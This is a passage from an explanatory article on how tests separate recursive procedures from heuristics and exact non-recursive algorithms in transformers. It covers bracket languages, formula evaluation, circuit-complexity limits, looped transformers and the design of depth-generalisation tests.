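# How tests separate recursive reasoning from surface pattern matching in language models

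## What separates a recursive procedure from pattern matching?

Many tasks given to language models involve nested parts, such as brackets within brackets, clauses within clauses, or function calls within function calls. A model can solve such a task with a recursive procedure, which works at any depth of nesting, or by pattern matching, which relies on features that happen to accompany the right answer in familiar examples. Both can produce correct answers, so researchers need tests that tell them apart.

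The logical formula (1 AND (0 OR (NOT 0))), where 1 means true and 0 means false, is a very small nested task. The standard way to evaluate it starts with the innermost bracket. NOT 0 is 1, which leaves (1 AND (0 OR 1)). Then 0 OR 1 is 1, which leaves (1 AND 1), so the formula's value is 1.

Another method never evaluates an inner bracket. A 0 in front of AND makes its bracket 0 whatever comes next, and a 1 in front of OR makes its bracket 1. The method finds the leftmost digit that settles its bracket this way, or takes the last digit of the formula if there is none, and flips it once for every NOT to its left. Here no digit settles its bracket, the last digit is 0, and one NOT precedes it, so the answer is 1. The method is correct at any depth for formulas of this shape, with a plain digit to the left of every AND and OR. It can fail if a bracket appears on the left. For ((0 AND 1) OR 1),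 it gives 0, but the right answer is 1.

A simpler solver could copy the first digit, which also gives 1. If the last digit changes from 0 to 1, the correct answer becomes 0, but the copied answer stays at 1. Copying is still right three times in four if the first digit and first operator are random, regardless of the formula's depth. Half the time, the first digit determines the value of the whole formula. In the other half, it has an even chance of matching the value of the rest.

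Working from the inside out is a *recursive procedure*, which solves a problem of any depth by solving smaller problems of the same kind and combining the results. Searching for a settling digit is an *exact non-recursive algorithm*, which is always right on its task but doesn't need to work through the levels in turn. Copying the first digit is a *heuristic*, a rule based on a surface cue that is right on many inputs and predictably wrong on others. Researchers often call both exact non-recursive algorithms and heuristics "shortcuts", which obscures the fact that only heuristics make mistakes on their task.

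A recursive procedure needs a *base case*, an input simple enough to answer directly, which in the formula is a single digit. It also needs somewhere to store unfinished work. Someone reading the formula from the left has to remember "1 AND", then "0 OR", then "NOT", and finish them in reverse order. The standard way to store them is a *stack*, a memory in which the last item put in is the first taken out.

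*Nesting depth* is the number of levels that lie inside one another, and *length* is the number of symbols or operations, regardless of nesting. For logical formulas, *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (2025) measures length by counting operators and depth by the tree of subformulas. The example has three operators and depth three, while ((NOT 0) AND (1 OR 0)) has three operators but depth two. Longer inputs tend to be deeper, so a test that lets both grow together cannot show which caused an error.

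### Brackets, sentences, formulas and calls

The most heavily studied nested task uses only brackets. A *Dyck language* is the set of balanced strings made of one or more kinds of bracket, so it can include ([]) but not ([)]. Depth is the number of brackets still open. In ([{}]), an example from *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), the depth after each symbol is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The most recently opened bracket that is still open is the top of the stack, and it alone determines which closing bracket may come next.

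Checking whether brackets of one kind are balanced doesn't require a stack. A non-recursive algorithm can do it exactly by adding one to a count for every opening bracket, subtracting one for every closing bracket, and accepting the string if the count never drops below zero and ends at zero. Counting fails with two kinds of bracket because the order of the open brackets matters. After ([ the next closing bracket must be square, and after [( it must be round, yet both strings contain one open bracket of each kind. A separate counter for each kind would accept the wrongly nested string ([)]. Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, attributes the failure to limited memory. The number of states that a fixed set of counters can distinguish grows only polynomially with the length of the input, while the number of possible orders of open brackets grows exponentially. Twenty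 open brackets of two kinds can appear in 1,048,576 orders, but counting the round ones distinguishes only 21 cases.

In 1963, Chomsky and Schützenberger proved a theorem that connects brackets to all context-free languages, which are those whose grammars rewrite each symbol by the same rules wherever it appears. Every such language can be obtained from a Dyck language of balanced brackets by keeping only the strings that pass a check with fixed, finite memory, and then relabelling the symbols. In that sense, as Merrill puts it, Dyck structure represents all hierarchical structure.

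Researchers can pose the bracket task as a yes-or-no question, but they then need unbalanced strings that a model can't identify from surface cues, and these are hard to write. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) therefore has the model list all the symbols that could legally come next after each symbol in the string. A model that gets every list right has also determined whether the string is balanced.

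Other families put the same demand in different clothes:

- *Centre-embedded sentences* place one clause in the middle of another, as in "the cat that the dog chased meowed". The reader meets cat, then dog, and must pair them with their verbs in reverse. Clauses added at the end of a sentence make no such demand.
- *Nested formulas* combine values at every level. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) uses expressions such as !((T&F)|(!(T|F))), where ! means NOT, & means AND and | means OR. Unlike the formula at the start, this one branches on both sides. Hunting for a settling digit happens to give the right answer here, but on formulas of this shape it is no longer reliable.
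- *Tree traversal* means visiting every point of a branching structure, finishing one branch before returning to the place where the next begins.
- *Nested function calls*, such as max(2, min(5, max(1, 3))), cannot return a value until the calls inside them have done so.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which may be words, pieces of words or single brackets. It represents each token by a long list of numbers, called its *hidden state*. A fixed number of *layers* then revise these lists. In each layer, *attention heads* move information between positions, for example from an opening bracket to the bracket that closes it. Small groups of artificial neurons then rework the result at each position.

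A *forward pass* is one run through all the model's layers, and it produces one output token. Because the number of layers is fixed, the number of sequential steps in a pass is also fixed, however deeply nested the input is. A *chain of thought* loosens this limit: the model writes intermediate text before its answer, and each token adds another pass that can use the text written so far. A *looped transformer* instead applies the same layers repeatedly. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* describes a looped transformer that was trained on formulas of depth 1 to 8 and still got more than 90% right at depth 14. Depth 14 is *out-of-distribution depth* for this network, meaning deeper nesting than any in its training data.

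Researchers look inside these networks mainly with probes and interventions. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some quantity, such as nesting depth, from the hidden states. In an *intervention*, researchers change the input or the hidden states to see what the output depends on. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* tests for presence and use separately.

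### Rival accounts and what they predict

Some of the most detailed evidence that language models rely on heuristics comes from arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* traced simple sums in language models to a sparse set of neurons, each of which responds to a pattern in the input numbers and promotes the answers associated with it. On this account, the model combines many rough rules, which together usually produce the right number. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gathers behavioural findings that also suggest heuristics. Models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and small format changes that preserve the meaning can change accuracy drastically.

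*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) disputes the view that models do arithmetic by heuristics alone. Its interventions revealed, across a range of models, that different groups of neurons produce different digits of a result, and it concludes that the process is structured and compositional. This is evidence against heuristics alone but not evidence for recursion, because adding digit by digit involves no nesting.

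A network can also contain more than one method. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) found subnetworks that generalise in different ways within the same transformer. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) describes a spectrum between the two, and argues that the structure of the training data determines where a model falls on it. The same model can take exact steps on a well-structured task and rely on statistics instead when the next step is ambiguous.

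The accounts come apart in what they predict:

| Account | Deeper inputs | Altered wording or format | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | Errors wherever the cue and the rule disagree; accuracy need not fall with depth | Accuracy moves when the cue moves | Changing the cue changes the output, even if the right answer stays the same |
| Exact non-recursive algorithm | Correct while the network can keep its count or search accurate | No effect while the task keeps its form | Changing the stored count changes the output |
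| Recursive procedure | Correct until memory or steps run out | No effect | Changing the stored value of an inner part changes the answer accordingly |
| Mixture | Correct on some deep inputs, wrong on others of equal depth | Can shift control from one method to another | Disabling one component can alter unfamiliar cases and spare familiar ones |

Suppose a network holds the value of (0 OR (NOT 0)) from the opening formula somewhere in its hidden states, and an experimenter overwrites that 1 with a 0. A network that evaluates recursively should now answer 0, because 1 AND 0 is 0, while one that copies the first digit should still answer 1.

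Testing at greater depth does not separate a recursive procedure from an exact non-recursive one, since both stay correct. The choice of task can help more, because a second kind of bracket rules out plain counting, and formulas that branch on both sides make the settling-digit trick unreliable. Some cases are borderline. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a construction for one kind of bracket that marks all adjacent matching pairs, ignores them, and then marks the pairs that have become adjacent. It works from the inside out, as recursion does, but it has only two rounds, so it is exact only for a language that stops at depth two.

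*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) shows how to compare such accounts. It specifies the candidate heuristics and the correct rule in advance, then measures how well each predicts the model's answers and fits the effects of interventions. The correct rule is judged by the same measures as the heuristics, even when the model scores well on the task.

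### Why correct answers are not enough

For any finite set of test strings, some machine with finite memory can sort them perfectly by storing each string with its label. Merrill uses this construction to make a point about learning, since the machine fits its sample but fails on new strings. Psychologists met the same difficulty when they tried to test people and animals for recursion.

In 2004 Fitch and Hauser played syllables to people and to cotton-top tamarins, a species of monkey. Some sequences alternated between two classes of syllable (ABAB), and others had a block of one class followed by an equal block of the other (AABB). The tamarins learned only the alternating pattern, while people learned both, which seemed to show a human ability to process hierarchy. But Sauerland and Trotzke (2011) point out in *Biolinguistic Perspectives on Recursion* that people may simply have counted.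 No particular A was tied to a particular B, so counting was enough, as it is for matching brackets of a single kind. Cho, Szkudlarek and Tabor (2016), in *Discovery of a Recursive Principle*, use "counting recursion" for patterns where only the number of symbols matters and "mirror recursion" for those where their order matters too.

Group averages can also hide how individuals solve a task. Ravignani, Westphal-Fitch and colleagues (2015), in *More than one way to see it*, trained ten keas (a species of parrot) and ten pigeons to pick out rows of tiles that followed one of the two patterns. Every bird scored above chance, but none convincingly mastered its pattern. A bird could do well by checking only whether a row began with two A tiles, or only whether it ended with two Bs. If half a group uses the first cue and half uses the second, the group's average can resemble mastery that no single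 bird has. A language model's benchmark score is also an average, taken over inputs on which the model may use different cues.

In *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022) trained two crows to peck four brackets in a nested order such as { ( ) }. They used brackets, which come in natural pairs, to try to rule out counting. They then showed the crows new combinations and rewarded any order. The crows produced a nested order in 80 of 212 trials, far above chance, and later did so with three pairs. Liao and colleagues concluded that crows have recursive abilities.

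Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, retell a simpler explanation found by Rey and Fagot. In training, the last two symbols always had a box drawn around them, so a crow could learn not to start with a boxed one. It would then peck the two opening brackets first. Training had also taught it which closing bracket directly follows the second opening one. Only one symbol then remained, since the crows already knew not to peck anything twice. A crow could therefore produce a nested sequence without understanding nesting. The explanation is strongest for two pairs, where only one symbol is left for the last peck. With three pairs, two symbols remain after the fourth peck, and Lind and Jon-And say only that the same account probably applies.

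Generalising correctly to greater depth does not show which method a learner used. Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, taught adults to touch a set of blue shapes in some order and then the matching red shapes in reverse. Participants began with two pairs and did well above chance on new sets of three and four, so by the usual standard they had learned a centre-embedded rule. Their timing, however, suggested that they were not using a stack. Each item should take about the same time to remove from a stack, but the gaps between touches shrank over the second half of the sequence. That fits a *queue*, a memory that can be read only from the front. To reverse the list, a person steps through it to the last item, then starts over to reach the one before, so each pass is shorter than the last. The stack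 and queue models made similar predictions for most of the data and differed clearly only on the longest nested sequences. Still, the most likely explanation is that people extended a nested pattern to new depths with an exact method that is not recursive.

No experiment can test infinitely many depths, so Cho and colleagues trained on levels 1 to *k* and tested on level *k* + 1, where the smallest finite-state grammar that covers the trained levels fails. Success at that level rules out that grammar but not a larger bounded one. Ferrigno and colleagues acknowledge that their tests, which stopped at eight items, cannot separate a bounded rule from an unbounded one. It is also impossible to tell from a nested pattern alone which kind of rule produced it. Martins, Cook and Villringer (2026) note in *Recursion beyond language* that a rule that embeds a structure in itself and a rule that only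 adds items at fixed levels can generate identical nested patterns.

### Competence and performance

Wrong answers are no easier to interpret than right ones, because a system can fail at a task it has the capacity to do. Linguists since Chomsky have distinguished *competence*, the capacity a system has, from *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt the terms to machines, defining performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and an anxious student may fail despite having it. People can no longer follow nested sentences after three or four levels, which Martins and colleagues attribute to limits on memory and attention.

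Researchers apply the distinction to a model's failures much less often than to its successes. Millière and Rathkopf describe three ways in which a capable model can fail. One is that the test demands something beyond the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a model may answer badly when asked which of two sentences is better English, yet assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied". Another is that the model has too few steps available, as when it must answer in one forward pass a question it could solve with a chain of thought. Arguments of this kind recur in the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts that this Apple paper reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models.

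The third possibility is that one method interferes with another. Transformers trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around like hours on a clock) can learn a general algorithm while memorised answers still cause errors on new sums. Their test scores improve once further training removes the memorised answers. Someone who saw only the early scores would wrongly conclude that the model had not learned the algorithm.

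Explaining a failure as hidden competence requires separate evidence, such as success once the obstacle is removed. Competence at a nested task also doesn't require recursion. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a giant table of memorised sums would not count as competence at addition, but that a general method would, even if no human uses it. By that standard, the adults who reversed their lists with a queue were competent at centre-embedded sequences, and so is a network that balances one kind of bracket by counting.

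## Can a transformer carry out recursion of unlimited depth?

What a transformer could do under ideal conditions is partly a mathematical question. Training adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that determine what its layers compute, but for some tasks no choice of weights would work at every depth of nesting. A transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers in one forward pass can match brackets at any depth without recursion, but it probably can't evaluate every logical formula. One that repeats its layers more often for longer inputs can evaluate any formula, sometimes with far fewer repetitions than the formula has levels.

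### One pass, a fixed number of steps

A transformer's layers run one after another, but each layer processes every position in the input at the same time, so the number of sequential steps in a forward pass is fixed. A *recurrent network*, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, takes a step for every symbol, which makes it slower to train on large amounts of text. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) suggests that any design that gains speed by being as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits on what it can compute.

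They made the limits precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a set of simple logic gates wired together without loops, and the longest path from an input to the output sets its number of sequential steps. Each circuit takes inputs of one length, so a task needs a family of circuits, one for each length. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, define the two classes of task that matter here:

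- *TC0* contains the tasks that circuits can solve in the same number of steps at every length. A gate can take any number of inputs and test whether at least half of them are 1, which lets the circuit count. The number of gates can grow only as a polynomial in the length.
- *NC1* contains the tasks for which the number of steps may grow with the logarithm of the length, so that doubling the input adds only a fixed number of steps. Each gate takes at most two inputs.

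Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Complexity theorists widely believe that NC1 contains problems that are not in TC0, but no one has proved it.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve only tasks in TC0, under three assumptions. The number of layers is fixed. The precision of the numbers inside the network grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which gives each number about as many bits as it takes to number the positions. The network answers in one pass without reading anything it has written, so the result doesn't cover chains of thought. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) shows that the limit on precision isn't essential, by proving that TC0 circuits can also approximate transformers with exact arithmetic, to within an error that is exponentially small in the input's length.

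### Why formulas are hard

In 1987 Buss proved that evaluating logical formulas is *complete* for NC1. This means that a very simple procedure can translate any task in NC1 into a formula to evaluate, so formula evaluation is as hard as any task in the class. A transformer with a fixed number of layers could evaluate every formula only if TC0 contained all of NC1. If it doesn't, as conjectured, every such transformer gets some formulas wrong, whatever its training.

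This conclusion would be hard to reach without the conjecture. Hahn (2019) points out in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that a direct proof that ordinary transformers can't evaluate all formulas would itself show that the two classes differ.

The result also concerns only inputs that can grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that a transformer might still solve such problems easily when inputs are short. The result doesn't apply to every kind of deep formula, either. Formulas with a plain digit to the left of every AND and OR are easy at any depth, because the settling-digit method from the previous section solves them.

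### Matching brackets with two layers

Brackets seem like the purest case of nesting, yet they are easier than formulas. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, describe a transformer with only two layers that reads the beginning of a string and works out which closing bracket could come next. Suppose it has read ( [ ] ( [ ] so far:

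| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | [ | ] | ( | [ | ] |
| Depth after the symbol | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Depth divided by position | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/3 |

The first layer computes the depth. An attention head attends equally to all the symbols so far, with each opening bracket worth +1 and each closing bracket worth −1. Because attention averages these values instead of adding them, the result is the depth divided by the position, as in the last row. This average doesn't yet identify the depth, since positions 3 and 6 both have an average of 1/3 but have depths of 1 and 2.

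The rest of the layer undoes the division and turns each depth *d* into an arrow with its own direction. The arrow's angle is arctan(*d* / (*D* + 2 − *d*)), where *D* is the greatest depth allowed. When *D* is 3, depths 1, 2 and 3 become angles of about 14, 34 and 56 degrees. Positions at the same depth have arrows that point in exactly the same direction, which an attention head can detect.

In the second layer, each position attends to the latest opening bracket at its own depth. The attention score has a large term for matching depth, a smaller one for being an opening bracket and a very small one for being recent. Position 6 has depth 2, as do the opening brackets at positions 2 and 4. The later one, at position 4, is round, so the next closing bracket must be round. A heuristic that matched the latest opening bracket regardless of depth would choose the square one at position 5, which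 has already been closed.

The search always finds the right bracket. If the latest opening bracket at depth 2 had been closed, the depth would have dropped to 1, and only a later opening bracket could have raised it back to 2.

This algorithm is exact but not recursive, because it counts and then looks something up instead of working through the levels in turn. Two layers are enough whatever the depth limit, and a third lets the network judge whether a whole string is balanced. Yao and colleagues also extend the method to unlimited depth by giving the network the string's length as an extra input, but they warn that training may not find this version.

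Their second construction matches brackets from the inside out, like the two-round one in *The Transformer Cookbook*, but works for any chosen limit on nesting depth. It uses one layer per level of nesting and one more to output the result. A network that used this method would fail when the nesting was too deep for its number of layers, while one that counted depth would not.

### Why Hahn reached the opposite conclusion

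Hahn had earlier proved that transformers can't handle brackets. The two results are compatible because their assumptions differ.

One of Hahn's proofs concerns *hard attention*, in which each head attends only to the position with the highest score. Fixing a small share of the symbols in the right way can then draw every head's attention to them, so that the output depends on only a handful of the other symbols, however long the string is. For brackets of one kind, Hahn sets the first fifth of the string to opening brackets and the last fifth to closing ones. The middle can still make the string balanced or unbalanced, but the output depends on almost none of it. Such strings get deeper as they get longer, so a limit on depth rules them out, which is why Yao and colleagues' layer-per-level network can use hard attention and still be correct.

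Ordinary transformers use *soft attention*, in which a head takes a weighted average over many positions. Hahn proved that in such transformers, changing one symbol in a string of *n* symbols changes the network's final activations by at most an amount proportional to 1/*n*. But changing one early bracket from round to square can change which closing bracket is correct. In very long strings, the network would therefore give nearly the same probabilities in both cases. This limits how confident the network can be in the correct bracket, but not how often it ranks that bracket first.

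The argument also requires that small differences inside the network stay small. Yao and colleagues get around this requirement with *layer normalisation*, a standard step that rescales the numbers at each position to a common size and can magnify a tiny difference by a factor that grows with *n*. This step undoes the division by position in the two-layer method. However, Strobl and colleagues note that all the implementations they know of add a small constant to keep the calculation numerically stable. The constant caps the magnification, so Hahn's limit on confidence should still apply to real networks if the strings are long enough.

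### Taking many steps at once

A bracket matcher with a depth limit needs only a finite number of memory states. Two kinds of bracket and at most ten levels allow 2,047 different stacks. A machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads each symbol is called a *finite automaton*. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows how a transformer can reproduce such a machine with far fewer layers than the machine takes steps.

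The method treats each symbol as a function, a list that gives the next state for every possible current state. It combines neighbouring functions in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single function covers the whole input. For example, if a light switch receives the sequence "press, press, wait, press", the first half leaves the light as it was and the second half flips it, so the whole sequence flips it. Each round halves the number of functions, so a thousand symbols take ten rounds.

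Liu and colleagues call a method a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input. Their shortcut is an exact non-recursive algorithm, not a heuristic.

Many automata don't even need more layers for longer inputs. A network can simulate the light switch by counting the presses and checking whether the total is odd. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that a large class of automata, the *solvable* ones, can be built from counters that wrap around and memory cells that can be overwritten. A transformer can reproduce each of these parts in one layer, so the number of layers it needs depends on how many states the automaton has.

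This method doesn't work for shuffling five objects. The input is a list of shuffles, and the task is to say where each object ends up. Counting how often each shuffle occurs isn't enough, because order matters. One way to see the effect of order is to perform shuffle A, then shuffle B, then undo A, then undo B. If order made no difference, every object would be back in its place, so any remaining displacement is due to order.

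With four objects, these leftover displacements generate a smaller set of shuffles. The leftovers of that set generate a still smaller one, and so on until only the shuffle that moves nothing remains, so a fixed number of counting stages can handle the sets one at a time. With five objects, the sets stop shrinking after the first step. The leftovers generate the 60 shuffles that consist of an even number of swaps, and the leftovers of those 60 generate the same 60 again.

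Barrington proved that combining a sequence of shuffles of five objects is complete for NC1, just as formula evaluation is. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore combine sequences of every length only if TC0 and NC1 are the same.

Brackets are an easier task for a transformer than a list of shuffles, even though brackets are all nesting and the shuffles have none. The difficulty for a fixed number of layers comes from how partial results combine, which is different from nesting depth. The two can occur together in phrases such as "the child of the enemy of Ann", which Strobl and colleagues compare to the shuffles because each added level of nesting changes which person the phrase refers to.

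### Letting the number of layers grow

A looped transformer can take more steps on longer inputs by repeating a block of layers more times. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that with about log₂ *n* repetitions on an input of *n* symbols, the transformer can simulate any finite automaton, including the one that shuffles five objects. The same weights work for every input length, whereas the construction by Liu and colleagues needed different weights for each.

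The result also gives a guarantee for ordinary transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 32 layers are enough for any given automaton on strings of up to about 54 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for about 220,000. Making the network wider helps much less, because the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the string length if the conjecture about TC0 is true.

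Their experiments followed the same pattern. They trained ordinary transformers to combine even shuffles of five objects and measured how many shuffles each network could combine with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling that number took about 4.8 more layers. On the fitted line, 6 layers correspond to about 23 shuffles and 24 layers to about 310. In six-layer networks, doubling the width added only about seven shuffles.

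Finite automata can't represent nesting without a limit, so this left open how many repetitions formulas and context-free languages would need. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, supplied an answer for both. Their networks can also use *padding*, blank symbols added after the input that give the network more positions in which to store intermediate results. The table shows how much padding and looping is sufficient for a string of *n* symbols:

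| Type of context-free language | Padding grows with | Repetitions grow with | Padding for 100 symbols, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | *n*⁶ | log *n* | 1 trillion |
| Unambiguous (each string has at most one structure) | *n*³ | (log *n*)² | 1 million |
| Unambiguous and linear (each rule leaves at most one part to expand) | *n*² | log *n* | 10,000 |

Ambiguous languages need so much padding because the network has to keep track of many ways to divide the same string. For most of them, the construction works in principle but is far from practical. By contrast, Jerad and colleagues proved that a looped transformer can evaluate any logical formula made of AND, OR and fixed values without padding, in a number of repetitions that grows with log *n*. The formula has to be in postfix notation, which puts each operator after the values it applies to, so "1 OR 0" becomes "1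 0 OR".

In all these results, the grammar is fixed and built into the weights. If the grammar is instead part of the input, as when a user describes a new language in a prompt, Merrill and Sabharwal note that looping a logarithmic number of times isn't enough, unless another widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

### A formula of depth *d* doesn't always need *d* layers

Evaluating a formula from the inside out takes one step per level. A faster method cuts the formula into pieces and works on all of them at once, even those whose inner value is still unknown. In the earlier example, (1 AND (0 OR (NOT 0))), "1 AND" and "0 OR" each keep the value inside them, and "NOT" flips it. In the first round, a network can combine the two outer levels into a single instruction to keep the value, while it works out that NOT 0 is 1. In the second round, it applies the instruction and gets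 1. A chain of a thousand levels takes about ten rounds.

Choosing where to cut a branching formula takes more care. Jerad and colleagues use Jordan's 1869 result that every tree has a point whose removal leaves pieces no more than half the size of the whole. Their method for context-free languages repeatedly splits a structure into an inner piece and an outer piece with a gap in it, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the structure's size.

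The fast method saves many rounds on a long chain, but few, if any, on a formula that branches evenly. With ten levels, such a formula contains 1,024 digits, and the base-2 logarithm of 1,024 is ten, so the fast method needs about as many rounds as working level by level. A model's number of layers therefore isn't enough to determine how deep a formula it could evaluate.

This also complicates the intervention test in the previous section, where an experimenter overwrites the stored value of (0 OR (NOT 0)). The two-round method gives the right answer without ever computing that value, so there would be nothing to overwrite. Like a recursive procedure, it solves smaller problems and combines the results, but those problems don't correspond to the bracketed parts of the expression. Another fast method, Jerad and colleagues' formula evaluator, does end up with a stored value for each operator.

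### What training finds

These constructions all show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and the experiments suggest that it often doesn't. Jerad and colleagues trained ordinary and looped transformers on several context-free languages and reported the best of five runs. The largest gain on the harder languages was for postfix formulas, where accuracy rose from 67% to 75% with looping. With looping and padding together, accuracy rose from 83% to 87% on brackets of two kinds and from 68% to 72% on palindromes. On formulas in ordinary notation it hardly changed, going from 80% to 78% with looping and to 81% with looping and padding.

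The direction of the gains mostly fits the theory, but the scores are well below what it allows. With suitable weights, an ordinary transformer could recognise balanced brackets of two kinds perfectly, and a looped one could evaluate every postfix formula.

A model can also score highly with an incomplete method. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers to reproduce 19 automata on sequences of 100 symbols. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy for every automaton, even those that track shuffles of five objects. This is consistent with the theory, because combining 100 symbols in pairs takes only seven rounds. But accuracy fell when the test sequences were longer than those in training.

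For the light-switch task, accuracy also fell when presses became more or less common than in training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network counted the presses and then relied on what it had learned about each total, so unfamiliar totals caused errors. Counting is part of an exact algorithm, but if the network has learned the second step only for familiar totals, the method as a whole behaves like a heuristic. Recurrent networks trained on the same task kept perfect accuracy.

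How a network represents position can decide whether it generalises to longer strings. Yao and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 700 symbols with eight kinds of bracket, then tested them on strings of up to 1,400. With at least two layers, three ways of representing position all gave nearly perfect results at the training lengths. Only one of them, a single number that increases steadily along the string as in the two-layer construction, stayed nearly perfect on the longer strings. Both the training strings and the longer strings had at most ten levels of nesting, so the experiment did not test greater depth.

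## How is a test of deeper nesting built?

In a depth test, researchers train a network on shallow structures and measure its accuracy on deeper ones. The test isolates the effect of nesting only if nothing else that affects the answer changes with depth. But deeper inputs are usually longer and put symbols in unfamiliar positions, and a network can sometimes guess their answers from the outer brackets alone.

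### Choosing the depths

*ListOps* (2018) introduced a popular nested task in which a network evaluates expressions such as [MED 4 8 5 [MAX 8 4 9]]. Here MAX gives 9, and the median of 4, 8, 5 and 9, rounded down, is 6. The dataset balances the operations but leaves the depth of each expression to chance, with an average of 9.6 levels. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Neural Data Router*, set the depths in advance instead. They trained networks on expressions with up to five levels, validated them on six, and tested them on seven and eight.

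A level of nesting makes an expression harder only if the answer depends on it. [MAX 9 [MIN 3 [MAX 2 7]]] has three levels, but no digit is larger than 9, so a network can answer correctly after reading only the first digit. Csordás and colleagues therefore measured *dependency depth*. They removed every branch whose value an operation didn't use and counted the remaining levels, leaving one in this example. They included equal numbers of expressions at each dependency depth.

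This prevents a network from scoring well by ignoring deep branches, but other heuristics still work. For example, [MAX 1 [MAX 2 [MAX 7 3]]] has a dependency depth of three, but a network can solve it by picking the largest digit.

Researchers also need a separate test on new expressions at the trained depths. A network that fails there hasn't learned the shallow task, so its failure on deeper expressions isn't evidence of a problem with depth. Csordás and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer that scored 98% on new ListOps expressions at the trained depths and 74% at depths seven and eight. Their Neural Data Router scored 100% and 99%. It lets each position keep its value unchanged until its inputs are ready, and its attention favours the nearest match.

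*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) makes this check a rule. It trained looped transformers on depths one and two, and reported only the runs that reached at least 95% accuracy on both. For arithmetic and ListOps, only one run in five qualified with each way of representing position. The qualifying runs had therefore learned the shallow task, but their accuracy fell towards chance immediately beyond the training depths.

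### Separating depth from length

A network can handle long inputs but fail on short ones that are more deeply nested. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) describes a small transformer that was correct on every flat input of 1,000 symbols but always failed on ((id)), which has only five. Its training data had at most one level of nesting. Adding deeper examples let it handle seven levels, but it stopped generalising to long inputs.

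A test can also keep the maximum depth fixed and vary only length. In *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network on bracket strings of up to 40 symbols. It kept about 80% accuracy on strings of up to 100,000 symbols, but no string had more than five levels of nesting. The test therefore measured only how well the network handled longer strings, and it might have done much worse with a sixth level.

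The most informative design is a grid that covers many combinations of nesting depth and input length. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026) uses such a grid for ListOps and also varies the number of values each operation takes. To isolate the effect of depth, the training data must include long but shallow inputs. Otherwise, the deeper test inputs may all be longer than any training input.

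Csordás and colleagues limited both their training and test expressions to 50 tokens. But success at one range of lengths may not carry over to another. *Beam Tree Recursive Cells* (2023) found that the Neural Data Router performed poorly on versions of ListOps with longer inputs. Even with a million training examples, it generalised worse than three other designs, and running it with up to 48 layers didn't help much.

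### Controlling position

A network can also fail on deeper inputs because it uses the wrong part of the input. Csordás and colleagues showed this with a task in which each letter stands for a function that turns one of eight symbols into another. Given "101 d a b", the network should apply d to 101, then apply a to the result, then b. They trained networks on up to five functions and tested them on nine or ten.

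One modified transformer scored 99% on the longer inputs in this order, but only 19% when the same problem was written backwards, as "b a d 101". The network produced its answer at the end of the input. In the backward order, the last function to be applied came first, so the network had to retrieve the result from the start. It had learned to look back a fixed distance, which was wrong for longer inputs. When Csordás and colleagues let the network use either relative distances or absolute positions, it scored 98% in both orders. The original failure was in locating the result, but from the score alone it would have looked like an inability to combine functions.

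Unfamiliar positions can also lower the accuracy of models that have learned a task well. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) shifted the position number of every token in public language models without changing the text. A shift of 256 places reduced accuracy by up to 52 percentage points in models that give each position its own code, but changed it by at most 0.03 points in models whose attention depends on the distance between tokens.

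Researchers can check whether position affects accuracy by moving shallow problems to the positions that deep ones will occupy, for example by adding irrelevant text before them. If accuracy on the shallow problems falls too, depth can't fully explain the lower accuracy on deep ones.

### A heuristic that works at every depth

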